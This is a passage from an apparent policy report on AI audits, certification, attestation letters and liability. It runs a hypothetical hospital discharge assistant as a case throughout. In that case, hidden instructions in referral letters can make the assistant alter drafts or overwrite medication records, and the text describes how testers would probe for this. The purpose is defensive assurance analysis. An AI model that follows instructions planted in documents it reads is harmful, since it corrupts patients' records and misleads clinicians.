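| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditor | Whenever a company has an audit | No | The auditor's registration |
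| California SB 813 | AI risks | Designated verifier | Voluntary | The law sets no list | The state's criteria for verifiers |
| White House accord | Controls, monitoring and detection | Auditor or evaluator working with the company | Not fixed | The accord sets no list | No promise to publish |

### Certifying how a company works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people. It then decides which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex it needs and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies any omissions. One control calls for documented ways of verifying and validating each system, but the organisation chooses the criteria.

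A certification body first checks the documents and then whether staff follow them. It returns every year for a shorter visit and repeats the full assessment after three years. Its auditors might ask to see the supplier's prompt injection tests, particularly if the supplier's risk assessment mentions prompt injection. They would not normally run such a test themselves by sending the assistant a malicious referral letter.

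The supplier could therefore earn the certificate honestly while the flaw remained. Its risk register might list the flaw with a responsible engineer and a repair date, and an auditor could reasonably take this as a sign that the management system works. The international rules for certification bodies forbid companies to use the certification mark on a product, or in any way that suggests the product conforms. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and nobody could have learned from that certification whether the jailbreak that Amazon found in June 2026 would work.

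The certificate is still some evidence that a report of a flaw will reach someone whose job is to deal with it. The hospital should check the certificate's scope, which may cover only one office or product line. It should also ask for the statement of applicability and any failings the auditors recorded at their last visit.

### Attacking the agent every quarter

AIUC-1 covers the product as well as the company. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools instead of only answering questions. The hospital's assistant counts as an agent because it writes to the record system.

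The certification has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to *axigetik*, an AWS Marketplace listing for a firm that helps companies prepare. Auditors review the operational controls once a year, and technical testing happens at least quarterly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the security part involves adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Different firms may do the auditing and the testing. BSI, a British certification company, audits the operational controls, while AIUC runs the technical retests between annual audits.

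A tester who hid instructions in sample referral letters and gave the assistant a working connector would probably find the hospital's flaw. A tester could miss it by only typing attacks into the doctor's request box, or by replacing the record system with a dummy that accepted no changes. If one malicious letter in 20 succeeds, a tester who tries 20 letters also has a 36% chance of missing the flaw. The hospital can't learn any of this from the certificate, so it should ask for the test report and check where the testers put the hostile text, how many attempts they made and which permissions the connector had.

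Quarterly testing is frequent compared with most certification, but if the supplier releases a new build every month, two builds in three may never undergo an outside test.

AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents, which gives it some of the same incentive to test strictly as the American insurers' laboratory. However, it also benefits when more companies adopt its standard, and companies may prefer one they can pass. Finding out which incentive is stronger would take a study like Janovsky and colleagues' work on Common Criteria.

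### What the EU will require of high-risk systems

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The Act doesn't define that level in numbers, but the supplier must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article's examples include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws".

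Article 9 adds a duty to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Under Article 13, the supplier must tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Together, these articles come close to a duty to test for known flaws and disclose the ones that remain. The hospital's flaw would surely fall under that duty, because prompt injection is widely known and the supplier can prevent the worst result by removing one permission. A supplier that signed a declaration of conformity with that permission still in place would have trouble defending the declaration.

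Whether anyone else checks depends on what the system is for. Article 43 distinguishes three cases:

- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the supplier may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards in full, or official specifications that stand in for them. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.
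- For the other uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, the supplier assesses itself.
- For AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws, the supplier follows the procedure in those laws. Many medical devices need a notified body.

Harmonised standards are technical standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a system whose supplier follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement. For Article 15, a standard could say how to choose an accuracy metric or how to test for prompt injection, which would leave suppliers less room to decide what "appropriate" means. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and they released the first draft for public comment, on quality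 management, only that October.

The EU changed the law in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing safety laws.

Drafting discharge summaries is not among the listed uses. The assistant would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, and that body would then also check the AI Act's requirements. If it is not a medical device, Articles 15 and 43 don't apply to it, though the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities might. If the supplier adapted the assistant to sort emergency patients by urgency, the high-risk duties would apply. Unless the new version was also a medical device, the supplier would judge for itself whether it had met them.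 The hospital would then get the instructions for use, but only authorities that asked for the technical file would see the test results in it.

### Illinois audits compliance with a framework

Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a "large frontier developer" must hire an independent auditor every year. The bill as it passed its first chamber (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) defines such a developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

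The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the law on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the company's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks, including which dangerous capabilities it looks for, how it reviews its safeguards and how it protects unreleased weights. The company has to follow the framework as well as publish it. If the company promises in its framework to test for a certain danger before each release, the auditor should find out whether it did, but the law does not require the auditor to repeat the tests.

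Under the same text, the company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs a report that describes the audit's methods, the company's internal controls and any material departures from the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is still little general agreement on what those are for frontier AI.

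The company redacts the report itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version, although the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. It is sensible to hide the details of an unrepaired jailbreak, which attackers could use. But if the state can't see the full report, only the company and its auditor can tell whether a redaction protects the public or saves the company from embarrassment.

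The hospital would learn nothing from the audit about the overwritten medication list. The hospital's supplier is too small to qualify. The developer of the base model might be large enough, but an error that harms one patient is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

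### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on auditing in September 2026, and both deal mainly with who may conduct audits. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

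Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work. They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months, and nobody may negotiate for a job there during the audit. The audit report must describe the results and the evidence for them and, where appropriate, suggest ways to address each deficiency. It must also state what the auditor did not assess and where access or evidence had material gaps.

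This duty to disclose gaps addresses a weakness of older certificates, which often left buyers unaware of what the evaluator had omitted. An auditor who examined the hospital's assistant without access to the connector would have to say so. But the report goes to the supplier, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the hospital would have to secure a copy through its contract.

SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors, that of independent verification organisation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), by 1 January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for this status and set procedures for suspending or removing it. Grounds to consider include misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the state will judge each applicant's competence and won't set a fixed list of flaws to test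 for.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments. The statute does not require anyone to hire a verifier before developing or deploying an AI system. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit done to one of the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive, so companies have some reason to get one.

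All three state laws let the audited company pay the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, and California does the same for verification organisations. These rules help, but an auditor on a fixed fee may still hope to be hired again. Murdoch and colleagues described the same pressure on Common Criteria laboratories. California can remove an auditor from its registry, but this will help only if the state uses that power.

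Other governments are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification and that a draft federal bill would have the government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers.

### Promises from the largest developers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term Trump now prefers for AI), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

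The accord is voluntary. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that competitors setting standards together could raise antitrust concerns. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four commitments is to publish the auditor's findings.

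The companies have since agreed dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim for the board committees to meet by the end of January. The auditors may therefore start before the minimum standards are agreed. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Crowell & Moring say includes many of the accord's principles. If passed, it would make those principles harder to abandon.

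The companies' promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" does not seem to cover the hospital's flaw, because the assistant overwrites a record using access that the supplier gave it. An auditor of the base model's developer would have no reason to look at the connector, and the supplier hasn't signed the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in an essay on 12 September 2026, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. An evaluator who is present while a model is being built could see the failed test runs that a finished report leaves out, and could ask why a release went ahead. How much outsiders learn will depend on whether the evaluators may publish findings the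 company dislikes and whether the company can end the arrangement at will. If an evaluator at Anthropic found that a Claude model follows hidden instructions unusually often, the finding would help a supplier building on that model, but it would not show what the supplier's connector allows.

### Grading how hard the auditor looked

An AI system can be called "audited" after two weeks of testing through a public interface or after a year-long audit with access to the company's records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes AI audits. The levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the system is, so a company could undergo a high-level audit and get a bad result.

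Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to the best outside evaluations that developers already commission. At level 2, auditors get more access to internal information and examine more of the organisation, so they rely less on what the company tells them. The top levels are closer to continuous verification. Level 4 is meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors, and could support agreements between countries that don't trust each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, but accept that the higher levels need further research.

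The proposal is for frontier developers, but the hospital could apply the same idea to its supplier. A level 1 auditor would have a good chance of finding the overwritten medication list by attacking the finished build. A level 2 auditor could also read the supplier's bug reports, and might find that an engineer had reported the connector's permissions months earlier and received no reply. Continuous checks would be most useful after a repair, because they could catch a later update that restored the permission. For a discharge-summary assistant, measures designed to defeat a deceptive supplier would probably cost more than they were worth.

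Buyers could mistake these AI audit levels for grades of safety, as they can with Common Criteria's assurance levels. Whenever a company quoted a level, it would therefore need to include the audit's scope and findings.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required them in hazardous industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied how to write them for advanced AI, and on 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed using them.

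A certificate requires the product or company to meet a standard that somebody wrote beforehand. With a safety case, the supplier has to explain why its own product is safe, and a reviewer looks for gaps in the explanation. This suits AI because the standards are immature and the products vary so much. For the hospital's flaw, the main claim might be "text in a referral letter cannot cause the assistant to change an existing entry in a patient's record". The supplier would support it with narrower claims:

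1. The connector accepts only "read this patient's notes" and "create a new draft". The evidence is the code and a reviewer's signed account of it.
2. The assistant's account in the record system has no permission to overwrite entries. The evidence is the account settings and a log showing that the record system refused an attempted change.
3. Nothing else on the server can reach the records. The evidence is the network settings and a search for stored passwords.
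4. The hospital will hear about any change to these arrangements. The evidence is an alert that staff have tested.

The supplier could not complete this argument while the flaw remained, because the connector's code contradicts the first claim and the account settings contradict the second. To support a different claim, that a hidden instruction never spoils a draft, the supplier would need test results, an estimate of how often doctors catch the errors, and a decision about how many errors the hospital can accept.

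The weakness is that the supplier writes the argument and wants it to succeed. In September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire, partly because the people responsible assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. A supplier whose assistant has run for a year without a complaint could easily make the same assumption about its third claim and stop looking for passwords on the server.

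The hospital should therefore ask someone with no stake in the sale to try to prove the safety case wrong. The reviewer should have a copy of the build, a test version of the record system and enough time to try routes that the supplier's argument does not cover.

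## What should an attestation say, and who answers for it if it is false?

A hospital can learn a lot from a reviewer who tries to break the safety case, but it also needs a short signed letter that states what the supplier promises. A useful letter names the exact build and the dated lists of flaws, gives a status or measured rate for each flaw, and has an end date. If the letter is false, the hospital can sue under its contract and a regulator may act. American authorities have pursued companies that overstated what their AI could do, including one that sold AI summaries to hospitals, but several of those companies paid little or nothing.

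### A letter for the hospital's assistant

A vague letter might read: "We have rigorously tested the assistant. It is highly accurate, secure and free of known flaws." The table below shows a more useful letter, with invented annexes, names and numbers.

| Field | What the supplier writes | How the hospital can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Build 4.2. Annex A lists the hashes of the weights, safeguard classifier and application. The library is version 2.3.5. | Recompute the hashes on its own server |
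| Configuration | Annex B gives the system prompt (the application's standing instructions to the model), the model settings and the sources in the index. The connector can only read one patient's notes and create a new draft. | Compare the settings, and try to overwrite an entry in a test record system |
| Flaw lists | CVE records for every component in the SBOM, as of noon on 1 October 2026, and version 3 of the hospital's hazard list | Repeat the scan with a copy of the list from that date |
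| Test | We drew 3,000 patients at random from the adult wards' summer discharges and generated one summary for each. Pharmacists compared the summaries with the notes. We had not used these notes to adjust the assistant. | Have its own pharmacist check a sample, and ask for the records of every run |
| Exclusions | Children's and maternity wards, notes not in English, and drafts that no doctor has checked | Compare the list with how staff use the assistant |
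| Other flaws | We searched our bug reports, customers' complaints and the base model publisher's notices, and found no other flaw that could harm a patient. | Send an auditor to read the same records |
| Signatory | The chief technology officer, by name, with authority to bind the company | Ask for proof of that authority |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if an event in annex C occurs | Check the date and the hashes |

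The letter also needs an entry for each flaw. The VEX answers work well for the library bug, but none of them fits an error that appears in one summary in several hundred. For flaws of that kind, the supplier gives an error rate.

| Flaw | Status on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A malicious weights file runs code | Fixed in library version 2.3.5 |
| A hidden instruction overwrites a record | Not affected, because neither the connector nor its account can overwrite entries |
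| A hidden instruction alters a draft | Affected. 14 of 200 test letters altered the draft, and an attacker may do better |
| The summary lists a medicine that a doctor had stopped | None in 3,000 summaries, so the rate is below 0.11% |
| The summary gives a wrong dose | 9 in 3,000 summaries, so the rate is below 0.58% |
| Wrong doses are more common for patients who needed an interpreter | Under investigation. None in 60 summaries, so the rate for these patients is below 5.4% |

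The rates are upper limits at 95% confidence. They are slightly higher than the usual formula gives because the pharmacists caught only nine in ten of the errors the supplier planted to test them.

The hospital could check the hashes, the library and the connector in an afternoon. Its own pharmacist could check 300 summaries in about 50 hours. A sample of 300 is too small to confirm a limit of 0.11%, but if the assistant listed stopped medicines in 2% of summaries, the pharmacist would almost certainly find at least one such error. The statement about other flaws is the hardest to check, because only the supplier knows what its engineers have reported.

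The hospital could not check anything in the vague letter this way. The supplier that wrote it may still win the sale, because the detailed letter lists nine wrong doses and a weakness that attackers can exploit. At a rate of 0.58%, a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would have 116 summaries with a wrong dose before doctors corrected them. A buyer who doesn't know that the rival product probably makes similar mistakes may prefer the supplier that mentions none.

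### When the letter stops applying

The letter stops applying when the supplier updates the weights, classifier or application code, because the hashes no longer match. Changing the system prompt should invalidate the test results too, and adding a tool should also invalidate the statements about hidden instructions, because the tool may give an attacker something new to misuse.

The index needs a looser rule, because staff add notes and guidelines every day and a letter that lapsed with each addition would be useless. The supplier could let the letter cover new documents of the kinds it tested and require a new test for any other kind, such as scanned handwriting.

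When somebody reports a new flaw, the supplier could have up to, say, five working days to investigate, and the rest of the letter can remain valid during that time. If the flaw could seriously hurt a patient, the hospital should switch the assistant off in the meantime and have doctors write the summaries.

The hospital also has to know when a letter is no longer valid. The supplier could publish a signed list of withdrawn letters for the hospital's server to check every morning, or issue letters that last only a few weeks. The web industry has tried both approaches with the certificates that identify websites. Browsers did not check reliably for withdrawn certificates, so the industry is reducing the maximum life of a certificate, which has been 200 days since March 2026 and will be 47 days in 2029. Software can renew a website's certificate in seconds, but renewing the hospital's letter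 may require pharmacists to read summaries.

A full test takes 500 hours at ten minutes per summary. The table compares ways to handle a supplier that releases a new build every month.

| Arrangement | Pharmacists' hours a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of every build | 6,000 | Takes more than three full-time pharmacists |
| Full test every quarter | 2,000 | Eight of the 12 builds never have one |
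| The hospital accepts a new build only once a quarter, after a full test | 2,000 | Repairs can wait three months |
| One full test a year, and 300 summaries for each other build | 1,050 | Even a clean result for those builds supports a limit of only about 1.1% |
| One full test a year, then a check of only the summaries that change | 775 if 5% change each month | Saves little if an update changes most summaries |

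The last arrangement is the best value for small updates. The supplier turns off the random element in the model's word choice, runs the same 3,000 notes through the new build, and has a program compare the summaries with the old ones. The pharmacists' verdict still holds for any summary that hasn't changed, so they read only the ones that have. The supplier must not tune the assistant to those notes, and should replace them at least once a year in case it has done so by accident. A new base model would probably change nearly every summary and so need a full test. The hospital could therefore accept new base models once or twice a year and take urgent security patches at any time.

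### Three cases of claims that companies could not support

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for deceptive claims. It did so against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software to makers of home security products. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, quotes the company's website as promising "zero gender or racial bias" and a system that "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". NIST had tested the company's algorithms and published error rates that differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support the first claim and too few to support the second. The company also claimed to have trained the software on "millions of faces", when it had pictures of about 100,000 people and had generated variants of those pictures.

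"Zero bias" is unclear for much the same reason as "free of known flaws". In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, one of the FTC's five commissioners, wrote that people can reasonably disagree about what bias means, and that he was not voting to define it. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view the company had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation. A supplier that signed the vague letter would likewise need evidence for every reasonable reading of "known". Ferguson wrote only for himself, but he relied on policy statements that the FTC has had since 1984.

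IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made its order final in mid-January 2025, as the law firm Faegre Drinker reports in *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The order imposed no fine, but it bars the company for 20 years from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. IntelliVision must record the method, the dates and results of all tests, the number of images, the number of different people in them, and anything that contradicts the results. Each violation could cost the company up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

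The hospital could copy much of that list into its contract. A supplier that had to report the number of patients as well as the number of summaries couldn't pass off variations on a few patients' notes as separate cases. If the supplier also had to record every test, it would find it harder to discard a bad run.

The case closest to the hospital's involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' conditions and treatment at at least four large Texas hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate" (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The announcement did not give a corrected rate.

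Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. To support such a claim at 95% confidence, a company would need about 300,000 independent trials without a severe hallucination. A pharmacist spending ten minutes on each would take 50,000 hours to check them. Pieces had more than 5.4 million summaries to choose from, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but it would have been hard to check enough of them and to decide which hallucinations counted as severe.

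The settlement addresses that second problem. Whenever Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either define the measure and describe how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim (*Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, from the law firm WilmerHale, 2024). The hospital should ask for both, because an auditor can confirm a number without the hospital learning what it measures. Pieces paid no penalty, although the Texas statute allows up to $10,000 for each violation (*Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, Privacy World, 2024). The agreement lasts five years, and the company told HIPAA Journal that the state could rescind it after one.

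Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, agreed to pay much more, $9.8 million, to settle claims over sales to US federal agencies between 2016 and 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The government alleged that the machines' software had security vulnerabilities, that Illumina lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing them, and that it had falsely claimed to follow ISO and NIST standards. The announcement doesn't mention any attack on the machines, and there was no finding of liability.

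The False Claims Act applies to people who knowingly make false claims for government money, and it allows the government to recover three times its losses. The Act would apply to the assistant if a federal hospital bought it. A private hospital would have to rely mainly on its contract for compensation. Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid, so the hospital should check that the cap doesn't apply to false statements in the letter. The supplier may be unable to recover its own losses from anyone, because publishers of open-weight models usually disclaim all warranties in their licences.

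### Cases from 2026

The FTC has become less willing to act against AI companies, but it still pursues false claims about what AI products can do. The law firm Holland & Knight calls this a "dual approach" in *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, a writing assistant that people could use to produce fake reviews, reasoning that a tool's potential for misuse was not enough to condemn it.

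In March 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI, which it had accused of misrepresenting how well its services performed and how much customers would earn. The judgment was for $18 million, but the operators could not afford it and had to pay only $50,000, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms would pay $930,000 in total over allegations that they had falsely advertised "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service.

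In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on companies that make their AI less accurate for an undisclosed purpose. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposal Warns Businesses On Accuracy Of AI Output* explains that the statement excludes ordinary hallucinations, so it would not cover an assistant that simply gets a dose wrong. A claim that the assistant never gets a dose wrong could still be deceptive. The proposal also calls for prominent disclosures, and fine print in the terms of service would not be enough. Even if that standard never becomes policy, the supplier would be wise to put its exclusions on the first page of the letter.

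State governments have begun much larger cases, all against OpenAI. Florida sued in June. Eight more states followed in October, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). Later that month Texas sued under the same consumer protection statute it had used against Pieces (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). On 17 November California sued over what it called deceptive safety claims, and Oregon asked for at least $2.035 billion. OpenAI responded to the Oregon suit by pointing to existing protections such as parental controls and promising to build more (KLCC, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). The courts have not yet ruled on these allegations.

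Several of the allegations concern what OpenAI knew. Oregon accuses it of marketing ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it lacked guardrails to protect them. According to the Savage Minds commentary *Defective Products*, Florida's attorney general claims that the company "ignored internal and external safety warnings". If a court accepts such claims, a company that investigated a danger and recorded its findings could be worse off than one that never investigated.

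### Why a duty about known flaws rewards not looking

An example shows how strong this incentive can be. There is a 30% chance that the assistant has a serious flaw. A search that is sure to find the flaw would cost the supplier $20,000, and repairing it would cost another $100,000. If the flaw exists and nobody finds it, it will cause $500,000 of harm.

A supplier that searches for flaws spends an average of $50,000, which covers $20,000 for the search and a 30% chance of a $100,000 repair. A supplier that doesn't search pays nothing if it is liable only for flaws it knows about, and it can truthfully state that it knows of none. Patients and the hospital then bear an average loss of $150,000.

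Under a "should have known" standard, the supplier would also answer for flaws that a reasonable supplier would have found. If it expects courts to hold it responsible more than a third of the time, not searching will cost more than $50,000 on average, so it will do better to search. Some rules already work this way. Pieces has to disclose "known, or reasonably knowable" limitations of its products, and the EU's AI Act covers reasonably foreseeable risks. The False Claims Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge, so the government could cite Illumina's allegedly inadequate system for finding vulnerabilities.

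It is hard to decide what a reasonable supplier would have found. Software makers have had decades to settle on routine checks, such as scanning components against the CVE list. There is much less agreement on how to check language models, and a court might excuse a supplier that tested its model with 50 hidden instructions even though 500 would have revealed the flaw.

The hospital can avoid some of that argument by requiring particular tests in the contract. A supplier that has to check 3,000 summaries for dose errors and report the result can't avoid learning about the errors it finds. But the supplier has little reason to go beyond the required tests, and it may tune the assistant to pass them, so the hospital should choose some tests itself and change them from year to year.

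Public lists of flaws also help, because a supplier can't plausibly claim ignorance of an entry that anyone can look up. The CVE list already does this for the library, but the lists for models are still too short to have much effect. Such lists depend on outside researchers, who need permission to test products and a promise that the supplier won't sue them for reporting what they find.

Employees often know about flaws before anyone else. The Illumina case began with a lawsuit by Erica Lenore, a former director there, who received $1.9 million of the settlement. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, so a company that avoids formal testing could still be sued if its staff notice a problem. An engineer at a supplier that sells only to private hospitals would get no such reward. California's SB 53 protects some employees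 of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but wrong doses at one hospital would not qualify. The contract could give the supplier's staff a confidential way to contact the hospital and forbid the supplier from punishing them for using it.

### Would strict liability discourage disclosure?

Strict liability would make the supplier pay for harm from a flaw whether or not it knew or should have known about the flaw. In the example, a supplier that didn't search would expect to pay $150,000, so it would have good reason to spend $50,000 on searching and repairing. Courts would not have to decide how much testing was reasonable.

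The objection is that such a supplier may search thoroughly and tell nobody. An injured patient has to show that the assistant was defective, and the supplier's own list of flaws would be strong evidence. Lawyers might advise the supplier to keep the list short, or to describe flaws only in meetings. A supplier that had to pay whenever a sentence in its letter proved false might also refuse to sign, or go back to a claim as vague as "rigorously tested". Small suppliers might leave the market because they couldn't afford the insurance.

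None of the settlements tests this objection, because they all concern claims that a company allegedly could not support. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may soon provide some evidence. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault when defective software injures someone, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Its own ignorance is not a defence, so it can't avoid liability by failing to look for defects.

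The worry about disclosure is reasonable, but it is mostly a reason not to punish honest entries in the letter, which the hospital's contract can treat differently from omissions. If the supplier lists a flaw and explains how to work around it, the supplier would owe the hospital a repair but no penalty. It would pay for harm from an unlisted flaw that the required tests should have revealed. If its records showed that it knowingly left out a flaw, the cap on its liability would not apply.
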